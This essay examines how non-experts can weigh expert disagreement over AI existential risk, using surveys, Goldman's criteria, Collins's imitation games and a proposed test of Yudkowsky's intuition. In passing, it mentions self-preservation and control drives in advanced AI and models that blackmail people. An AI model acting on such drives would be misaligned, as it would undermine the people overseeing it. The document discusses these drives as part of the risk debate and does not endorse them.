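The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert. He called a statement "esoteric" if only experts can judge whether it is true, and "exoteric" if a novice can. An esoteric statement can become exoteric over time. Few people today can say whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will know. If someone keeps making such predictions correctly, a novice can infer that she knows something, without learning any astronomy.

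Outsiders cannot currently check the claim that superhuman AI will kill everyone. They could check it later only if it is false, because nobody would be left to see it come true.

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the arguments as the novice sees them, agreement among experts, credentials, interests and track records. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replied that this evidence is least useful where people most need it. In a lasting dispute, both sides usually look respectable on all five counts, and only an expert can tell which side merely appears so. Levy thinks people mostly use such evidence to extend their existing trust to new sources.

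### Watching the experts argue

Goldman accepted that a novice can't judge most of what experts say to each other. But the novice can notice if one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, which is some sign that the first knows more. Speed and polish are much weaker signs, because people can learn them by practising. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater.

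An outsider to the alignment dispute can see a gap in each side's case but can't easily tell which is worse. Yudkowsky had few advance predictions to offer when Ngo asked for them, and Leike concedes that nobody has solved the alignment of superhuman AI.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides some evidence about how these arguments affect people who are new to them. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard event where Soares, of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

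| How much they had heard about the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Those who had heard only a little also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. This could be because they were hearing a good argument for the first time, or because they had not yet heard the best replies to a bad one. Ten self-described experts, two of whom changed their minds, are too few to show which explanation is right. But a novice should probably be suspicious of how convincing either side sounds on a first hearing.

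### Counting heads

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI better than humans at everything would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most gave a lower chance. Kestin and Soares report a median of 5% and an average of 16.2% for a similar question from 2023.

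Well-known researchers differ far more than this. Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of catastrophe at 99% and Yann LeCun at under 1%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, according to Klainerman (2026) in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and found sharp disagreement about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. Misalignment was one of the more disputed risks, because there are no past cases from which to estimate how often it leads to disaster.

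So an outsider can conclude from a head count only that many experts take catastrophe seriously and few are nearly certain of it.

Even these conclusions depend on how independent the experts are. Suppose that an expert is three times as likely to call AI dangerous if it is dangerous as if it isn't. If you started at 50%, her verdict should raise your estimate to 75%. A second, equally good expert who reached the same view independently should raise it to 90%, because the odds go from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1. If he only repeats what she says, you should stay at 75%. In general, Goldman showed, the second verdict multiplies the odds by

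(chance that he agrees with her if the claim is true) / (chance that he agrees with her if it is false)

Someone who follows her 80% of the time, whether or not she is right, contributes 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, which changes nothing.

Many pessimists learned to think about AI from Yudkowsky's essays, and many practitioners learned their trade from one another at a few companies. Each group should therefore get less weight than it would if its members had formed their views independently. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that agreement must always be independent to count as evidence. One reason to agree with him is that people choose whom to follow. If a hundred capable people compared several teachers and chose the same one, their choice is some evidence that the teacher is good.

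It is also hard to say how much dependence is too much. Levy points out that scientists must constantly rely on each other, as when a biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust. He thinks only someone who knows a field well can tell healthy reliance from groupthink.

### What the sceptics have read

Credentials show that other experts think someone is competent, but they don't always show what that person is competent at. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who worked on AI and got answers from 111. Most respondents were academics, and about 9% were safety researchers.

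Much of Yudkowsky's case depends on "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. But 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so many accepted roughly this idea without knowing its name.

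In Field's survey, experts who knew the safety literature tended to be more worried. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than humans) at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, an outsider should give less weight to a sceptic's credentials in machine learning.

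Alternatively, people who were already worried may have sought out the literature. People who know the technical terms of astrology are more likely to believe in it, but that doesn't mean astronomers would believe in it if they read more about it.

The survey can't tell these explanations apart, and the link it found is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The few safety researchers could have produced most of that by themselves. On a five-point scale, they agreed that the risks are overstated about 1.75 points less than everyone else did, and answers had a spread (standard deviation) of 1.19. Suppose that they also rated their familiarity two points higher, that familiarity had a spread of 1.3, and that within each group it had nothing to do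 with worry. The correlation would still be

0.09 × 0.91 × 2 × (−1.75) / (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.19

Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which people presumably join because they are already worried.

For now, an outsider has little reason to write off the sceptics as uninformed. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, teaching people the arguments should change their minds. Field had respondents read a short passage, and the views of those who read about the dangers of AI barely changed. The Harvard newcomers did change their views, but before the event, people who had heard a great deal about the topic were no more worried than those who had heard little. This is only weak evidence against the idea that knowledge produces worry, since everyone there had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. The Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week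 project is a better test. Working closely with worried people barely changed the sceptics' views, though most of these sceptics were superforecasters, and AI researchers might respond differently.

Practitioners can make the opposite complaint, because Field found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning. Credentials also do little to settle the question among the most decorated researchers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have both warned that AI could endanger civilization, while LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, thinks the chance of catastrophe is negligible.

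### Interests and track records

Goldman cited a study of published reports on new cancer drugs as evidence that experts' interests affect their conclusions. Reports funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. An outsider should therefore expect AI companies to be too reassuring about their own products. But Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10–25%. People usually deserve more trust when they speak against their own interests, though a warning about AI's power may also impress investors.

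Pessimists have interests too. Soares helped to survey the audience of his own talk, and the Cambridge fellowship funded Field's survey. To their credit, Kestin and Soares pointed out the experts who did not move toward Soares's view. An outsider can reasonably discount both sides' claims a little, but he still won't know which side is right.

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence, especially when a question has countless possible answers. Nobody could guess the series of steps that lands a spacecraft on the Moon, and to a lesser degree the same is true of finding training data that stops a model from blackmailing people. Once novices have confirmed that someone is an expert, they also have some reason to trust the people she trains or recommends. Alignment researchers can start such a chain of trust from successes in computer security or model training, but nobody has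 a track record with superhuman AI, and the public forecasting records on both sides are mixed.

Even a good track record can be hard to interpret. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces your brake pads. If the new pads work, you know he can replace brake pads, but you still don't know whether you needed new ones. Similarly, if an AI company takes a pessimist's advice and nothing goes wrong, outsiders can't tell whether the advice was necessary.

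### How would Coral know?

Experts also face the recognition problem when judging themselves. In MIRI's first dialogue, Amber asks Coral whether her high opinion of herself might come from the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at something to overrate their ability. Coral says that readers who think they can feel the difference between deep and shallow security ideas should try to come up with their own ideas that "resonate in you the same way". She adds that overconfident people will be overconfident whatever she says. In her view, someone who worries more about overrating himself than about underrating himself probably has an emotional problem, not a high standard of evidence.

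But a person who follows this advice has to rely on the sense of depth that is in question. The amateur who invents a terrible cipher presumably feels his idea is deep, and Kahneman still felt he could pick good officers after the figures had shown he couldn't.

Nguyen explains in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* why asking other experts may not help. He calls a subject a "cognitive island" if you already have to be an expert in it to recognize its experts. Such a subject has no test whose results outsiders can judge, and no other subject with such a test depends on it. Particle physics is not an island, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that their reactors work. Morality and art may be islands. On an island, someone with bad judgment will choose advisers who share his mistakes, and their agreement will make him more confident in those mistakes, even if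 everyone is honest and hard-working.

Nguyen doesn't think this makes experts useless. If an adviser keeps giving you arguments that you come to recognize as better than your own, she probably knows more than you do. But this method works only for people whose judgment is already fairly good, since a fanatic can be just as impressed by a more eloquent fanatic.

In computer security, Coral could answer Amber by listing systems that she had expected to fail and that attackers later broke. In alignment, experiments on existing models let outsiders check only some of the experts' claims.

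A reader of the second dialogue described how one medical equipment company avoided the man in the suit. It sent an employee it already trusted to training courses and hacker conferences, and let him make mistakes. After some years he could judge consultants' work and hire real professionals. Collins would say that he had gained at least interactional expertise. The reader warned that this would stop working if every company tried it at once, because the newcomers would mostly meet each other.

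A government could do something similar by sending people it trusts to spend a few years among both pessimists and practitioners. These people might adopt the views of whichever group they joined first, so it would be wise to start some in each. The government could then see whether they ended up agreeing, and whether they could state each side's case well enough to satisfy that side. The medical company could also check whether anyone broke into its systems.

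## Can each side state the other's view?

If an intuition can't be conveyed, people who lack it should fail when they try to pass as someone who has it. Sociologists have run such tests with physicists, blind people and several other groups. A similar test could show how well a newcomer to the alignment dispute understands each camp, and whether the camps understand each other.

### Talking like a physicist

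From the mid-1990s, Harry Collins, who had earlier studied the laser builders, spent about ten years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time. He couldn't do their calculations or help build their detectors, but he found he could argue with them about their work. He called this "interactional expertise", meaning fluency in a specialty's language and judgments without the ability to do its work.

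*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) quotes from an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors 4 kilometres long. Collins said the physicists needed to do more research on noise first, using their 40-metre prototype. Barish answered that the prototype's noise was already nearly low enough, and that making the detector a hundred times longer would make up the difference. Collins asked whether the prototype had been using "power recycling", which the large detectors would need to get enough light. It had not. When Collins asked whether the change could bring in new kinds of noise, Barish said "Of course", though he thought such noise would be tedious to remove rather than a fundamental obstacle.

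In notes for publication, Collins stopped the transcript just before his question about power recycling and challenged readers to work out what he would say next. He wanted them to notice that a clear explanation can make you feel you understand a subject even when you couldn't continue the argument. A reader who has followed Coral's explanation of the password hash may be in the same position.

Collins and Evans think that a specialty's language can develop only among people who do the work, but that an individual can learn the language, and the understanding that comes with it, from conversation alone. Their example is a lion cub that can talk. If people raised it, it would learn to recognize and discuss chairs, although its legs are the wrong shape for sitting on one. They propose that someone who has only talked with practitioners can, in principle, become indistinguishable from them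 in any test that involves only talk.

They admit that this is hard to prove or disprove, because a person may fail the test for lack of time with the practitioners or pass it after picking up some practical experience along the way. But if they are right, Yudkowsky could be wrong to think his intuition can't be conveyed, even if he is correct that he can't explain it in an essay. A critic who talked with him and his colleagues for several years might pick it up.

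### The imitation game

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with an "imitation game", based on the parlour game that inspired the Turing test. A judge who belongs to a group sends written questions to another member and to someone pretending to be a member, then tries to tell which is which.

Collins, Evans and colleagues describe their first experiments of this kind in *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006). The experiments involved colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch, who can name a note just by hearing it. In Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You--Even When They're Wrong*, Collins said he chose colour-blind people because they have spent their whole lives among people who talk about colour. If hearing that talk is enough to learn to discuss colour as others do, a judge with normal colour vision should be unable to spot a colour-blind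 person who pretends to have it too. Someone with normal colour vision who pretends to be colour-blind should be easier to spot, since most people seldom hear colour-blind people discuss how things look to them.

Slides from the Cardiff School of Social Sciences give the results for both experiments and for a later one with blind people. The score is

(right guesses − wrong guesses) / all guesses

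where answers from judges who weren't sure count as neither right nor wrong. A score of 0 means that the judges did no better than chance, and 1 means that they were always right.

| Trait | People with the trait pretend to lack it | People without the trait pretend to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-blindness | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Perfect pitch | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Blindness | 0.13 | 0.86 |

In all three cases, people did much better at imitating a group they had lived among. The result of the blindness experiment surprised Collins and Evans, who had expected to find the limit of what people can learn from talk. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Modified Imitation Game* that some people in that experiment played more than one role, and that the analysis wrongly treated their results as independent. But they also found evidence that people can acquire this kind of tacit knowledge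 through immersion, in their own experiment where blind and sighted people described how they would cross a street.

Collins had taken the test himself before the experiment with blind people. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven questions, and Collins and a second physicist from the field answered them. One question was whether a radio wave could affect a detector with electrically charged mirrors in the same way as a gravitational wave. Nine other physicists in the field read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven couldn't tell which was his, and two thought he was the physicist (Collins, 2016, *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*).

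The result is impressive, but all nine judges read the same few pages, so it is closer to one test than to nine. If the two who chose were guessing, there was a one in four chance that both would be wrong. The rules also helped Collins. The questions involved no mathematics and nothing personal, such as who had supervised his doctorate, and the organizers edited the answers to remove stylistic clues.

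In *Spot the physicist*, Physics World's reviewer objected particularly to the ban on mathematics. Collins and Evans had argued that many physicists hardly need mathematics, but an experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the reviewer that it was central to his work. The reviewer would rather have a physicist from another field referee a technical paper than a sociologist who had passed the imitation game.

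A second game in 2015 gives some evidence on this. Collins had spent much less time with the physicists in recent years and wanted to see how far his expertise had faded. This time several kinds of people answered eight new questions, and several kinds of judges marked each answer out of four.

| Who answered | Marks from gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from social scientists familiar with Collins's work | Marks from other social scientists |
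|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists familiar with Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The astronomers and astrophysicists worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists, yet they averaged only 2.4 points per answer, on a scale where 2 meant "unconvincing". Physicists from a neighbouring field may therefore make poorer referees than the reviewer supposed. But nobody in this game had to referee a paper, and a paper might contain a mathematical mistake that Collins couldn't find. Two physicists from another university also marked the answers. One gave nearly everybody the same mark, while the other gave the specialists 25 but Collins and the non-experts 19. Collins found this puzzling and suspected that his style had given him away.

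The last column of the table shows that social scientists who knew nothing about the field gave everyone about the same mark, so an imitation game needs expert judges. This also suggests that Coral was right to worry about investors who choose a man in a suit.

Collins also marked the answers himself and thought the physicists had misunderstood why anyone would build a detector underground. After many inquiries, he discovered that his own explanation, about wind changing the density of the air, was ten years out of date. Interactional expertise fades when people stop talking to the experts, and AI changes much faster than gravitational-wave physics. A theorist who talked a lot with people training models in 2021 may no longer understand how they think, and a critic who last read Yudkowsky in 2008 could make a similar mistake about him.

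### Caplan's test

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a political version of the game. His fellow economist Paul Krugman had said that liberals could explain what conservatives think but that conservatives couldn't do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, suggested that he join five liberals with doctorates in social science in an online chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and vote on which was the impostor. Krugman would then do the same among libertarians. Caplan called this an "ideological Turing test" and thought the ability to pass it was a sign of objectivity and wisdom.

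Caplan's test is about a viewpoint, whereas the physicists tested Collins's grasp of a craft. They could check his answers against theories and instruments that don't depend on anyone's opinion of him. Liberals judging whether Caplan sounds like a liberal can only compare his answers with what liberals say. Someone can therefore pass Caplan's test by learning which arguments believers find convincing, how they answer objections and what they would never say.

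People in both alignment camps tend to think that their opponents haven't understood them. If a critic can state Yudkowsky's view so well that his allies take the critic for one of them, they can't say that the critic disagrees because he doesn't know the argument. But they could still say that the critic lacks the skill behind it. A student could repeat Coral's whole lecture on passwords and have no idea how to protect Mr. Topaz's drones. Being able to state a view doesn't show that someone finds it convincing either, since former believers can often still state their old view perfectly well.

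Failing to state the other side's view also proves less than it seems to. Astrologers could probably spot an impostor who had studied astrology for only a week. That would show that astrologers share a body of ideas that takes time to learn, but not that they can predict anything.

A group's shared knowledge includes whom to ignore. In 1996 Joe Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave research whose claims the field had come to reject, published a paper that looked entirely respectable. Collins asked physicists what they thought of it and found that he was the only person who had read it. He says this kind of judgment takes years to acquire, and he felt the loss of it most strongly when he drifted away from the field. A good impostor in either alignment camp would have to know whose work its members dismiss, but that knowledge would not show whether they were right to dismiss it.

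### Paraphrase and correction

Nobody seems to have published a formal ideological Turing test between the alignment camps, but Ngo and Yudkowsky often tried to state each other's views in their 2021 conversations.

Ngo wrote summaries during the discussion, and Yudkowsky asked for many small changes, for instance to phrases such as "will happen". In November, Yudkowsky added a note above the first conversation in Ngo and Yudkowsky because people kept summarizing it badly. He asked readers to write "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is", explaining that what he spends time on depends on what the other person finds hard to accept. For example, he used to have to argue that superintelligence was possible at all, but most of the people he now talked to got stuck on other points.

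That is a reasonable request for a summary, but it would make an ideological Turing test very difficult. A player who only repeats what Yudkowsky said on particular occasions is safe from correction but shows little understanding. To pass for a believer, the player has to know which arguments matter most and what Yudkowsky would say to someone new.

Ngo made that kind of guess in the second conversation, wrongly taking self-improving AI to have been the central idea in Yudkowsky's early writing. The two then cleared this up. Yudkowsky said he had written so much about self-improvement because other people got stuck there, and that he had expected it to carry AI far beyond human level, not to get it to human level.

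They also used the word "miracle" differently. Yudkowsky had said that people should keep their minds open for one, and Ngo took him to mean an event with a negligible chance of happening. Yudkowsky meant unexpected good news that people should prepare to use, though he put the chance that such news would save humanity at less than 10%. After this exchange, Ngo said he was much less sure how far they disagreed.

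Yudkowsky did no better at stating Ngo's view. He suggested that Ngo was expecting one particular miracle, involving consequentialism. Ngo said this was only partly right because he had a broad range of possibilities in mind. Yudkowsky later wondered whether he had already refuted Ngo's idea in passing, but the idea he had in mind was not Ngo's objection.

Just before that, Nate Soares of MIRI, who was moderating, had offered to put into words some of the arguments that Yudkowsky was wrong about consequentialism. Ngo was happy for Soares to try. Yudkowsky thought the conversation had already become too general and wanted specific ideas he could refute. Trying to refute specific ideas may be a good way to test them, but it does not show whether he could have stated the opposing case himself.

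Correcting these mistakes took no special intuition. Each man needed only a sentence or two to explain what he had meant, so the missing knowledge was what Collins calls relational. The most promising example of a deeper gap was Yudkowsky's remark that he can look at something for a few seconds and see how it steers towards a result, while others see this only when somebody is consciously thinking about consequences. But that disagreement was also partly a misunderstanding. Yudkowsky had said that "you" can see a concept such as honour as helping to reach a destination. He meant an observer, but Ngo thought he meant the person acting honourably.

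Ngo did pass one small test. He said he had a rough idea of what Yudkowsky believed about governments, and Yudkowsky protested that Ngo was attributing a weak position to him. Ngo then guessed that Yudkowsky's view ruled out deep cooperation on AI between the United States and China before AI had caused any disasters, and Yudkowsky agreed. The question wasn't hard, since plenty of people who are cynical about politics would have given the same answer, but a guess about a specific answer is much easier to check than a summary.

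### Understanding without agreement

The opponents in the Forecasting Research Institute's "adversarial collaboration" had eight weeks, but they ended almost as far apart as they began. That result doesn't show whether the sceptics didn't understand the worried participants' reasons or understood them and were not convinced. An ideological Turing test at the beginning and end could have distinguished between these explanations.

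Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disagreements without bringing the opponents together. They took what guests said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, in episodes from 2018 to 2026, and used AI models to break it down into conclusions and the premises behind them. Each premise was a claim about present facts, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgment. The models then compared optimists' arguments about existential risk with pessimists' and picked out the claims the two sides disagreed on.

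One comparison was between Yann LeCun, who thinks the risks are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks controlling superintelligence forever is as impossible as perpetual motion. Both men would consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether good AI systems could repair damage done by bad ones.

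Other pairs followed a similar pattern. Claims about causes made up 29% of the premises but 40% of the basic disagreements, and forecasts made up 11% and 26%. Claims about present facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the basic disagreements. Koçak and colleagues note that the Forecasting Research Institute's project had also traced the dispute mainly to causes and forecasts rather than moral values.

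They also found that 76% of the conclusions, across all the AI topics they studied, rested on at least one unstated premise. The AI models could usually fill in the missing premise, and two human reviewers accepted 196 of the 200 reconstructed arguments they checked. The omissions therefore seem to give little support to people who say they can't put everything they know into words. Yampolskiy, for example, left out the premise that nobody has kept a complex piece of software free of bugs indefinitely, presumably because he thought it was too obvious to mention.

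Much of what people leave unsaid in this dispute is therefore easy to state. The method can't show that all of it is, because the models fill gaps with whatever would make the speaker's argument complete and sensible. If the speaker relies on an intuition he can't state, they will put a tidy premise in its place. One can check by asking him whether that premise is what he meant, as Ngo did with Yudkowsky.

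### A fair test

A test of whether Yudkowsky's intuition can be conveyed would need to use new problems, as Collins's game did, so that nobody can pass by memorizing what Yudkowsky has written. It would also need to include people who disagree with him, as Caplan's game would.

Yudkowsky would begin by naming perhaps twenty people who he thinks have the intuition. Half of them would be judges and the other half would answer questions. They would compete against three groups of pretenders, all of whom reject his conclusions:

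- people who train models and have read little of his work
- people who train models and have studied his writing closely
- people who train models and have spent at least a year talking regularly with him and his colleagues

Participants would read several unpublished alignment proposals of varying quality. For each one, they would identify any flaws, predict the author's likely reply and answer it. Like Collins's challenge to his readers, this requires being able to continue the argument. An editor would rewrite the answers in a plain style. Participants could not use AI, because a language model that has read all of Yudkowsky's essays might imitate him better than any person could.

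Arsal and colleagues had judges read one answer at a time and say whether it was genuine, which avoids giving a pretender an easy win over a genuine player who happens to answer badly. It also lets researchers separate good judges from trusting ones. Their measure is

d′ = z(genuine answers accepted) − z(pretenders' answers accepted)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Suppose that one judge accepts 90% of genuine answers and 80% of pretenders' answers. Another accepts only 60% of the genuine ones but 20% of the pretenders'. Their scores are

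1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44

0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09

The first judge recognizes more of the real believers, but the second is much better at telling the two apart.

The test would also have to be larger than Collins's first one. If half the answers were genuine and judges were only guessing, they would get at least 26 out of 40 independent judgments right about 4% of the time. Judges with a true accuracy of 70% would reach that mark about 81% of the time. The organizers would need many different players and proposals to keep the judgments reasonably independent.

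If the judges couldn't recognize even the people Yudkowsky had named, there would be little reason to think that those people all share an intuition. If the judges recognized them but mistook the careful readers for them as well, most of what the named people share would already be in his writing. If the judges could tell the readers from the named people, but couldn't do the same for those who had spent a year in conversation, then people could pass the intuition on, but only by the slow route that Polanyi and Collins describe.

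Yudkowsky's claim would gain the most support if the judges caught all three groups of pretenders. A defender of Collins could still object that a year was too short, since Collins had spent most of a decade with the physicists before his test. The organizers could partly answer this objection by testing the third group every year. If its members became steadily harder to catch, that would suggest the skill can be conveyed, though slowly.

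The same test should also be run in reverse, with theorists reading unfamiliar training curves and transcripts and saying what they would check next, and experienced practitioners judging their answers. The judges should be free to ask about code and mathematics. Otherwise the test would invite the complaint that Physics World made about Collins.

Neither version would show whether the intuition is any good. The organizers could test that by including some proposals that a laboratory had already tried, and asking every player to predict the unpublished results. If the people with the intuition always recognized each other but predicted no better than the pretenders, they would be in the same position as the astrologers.
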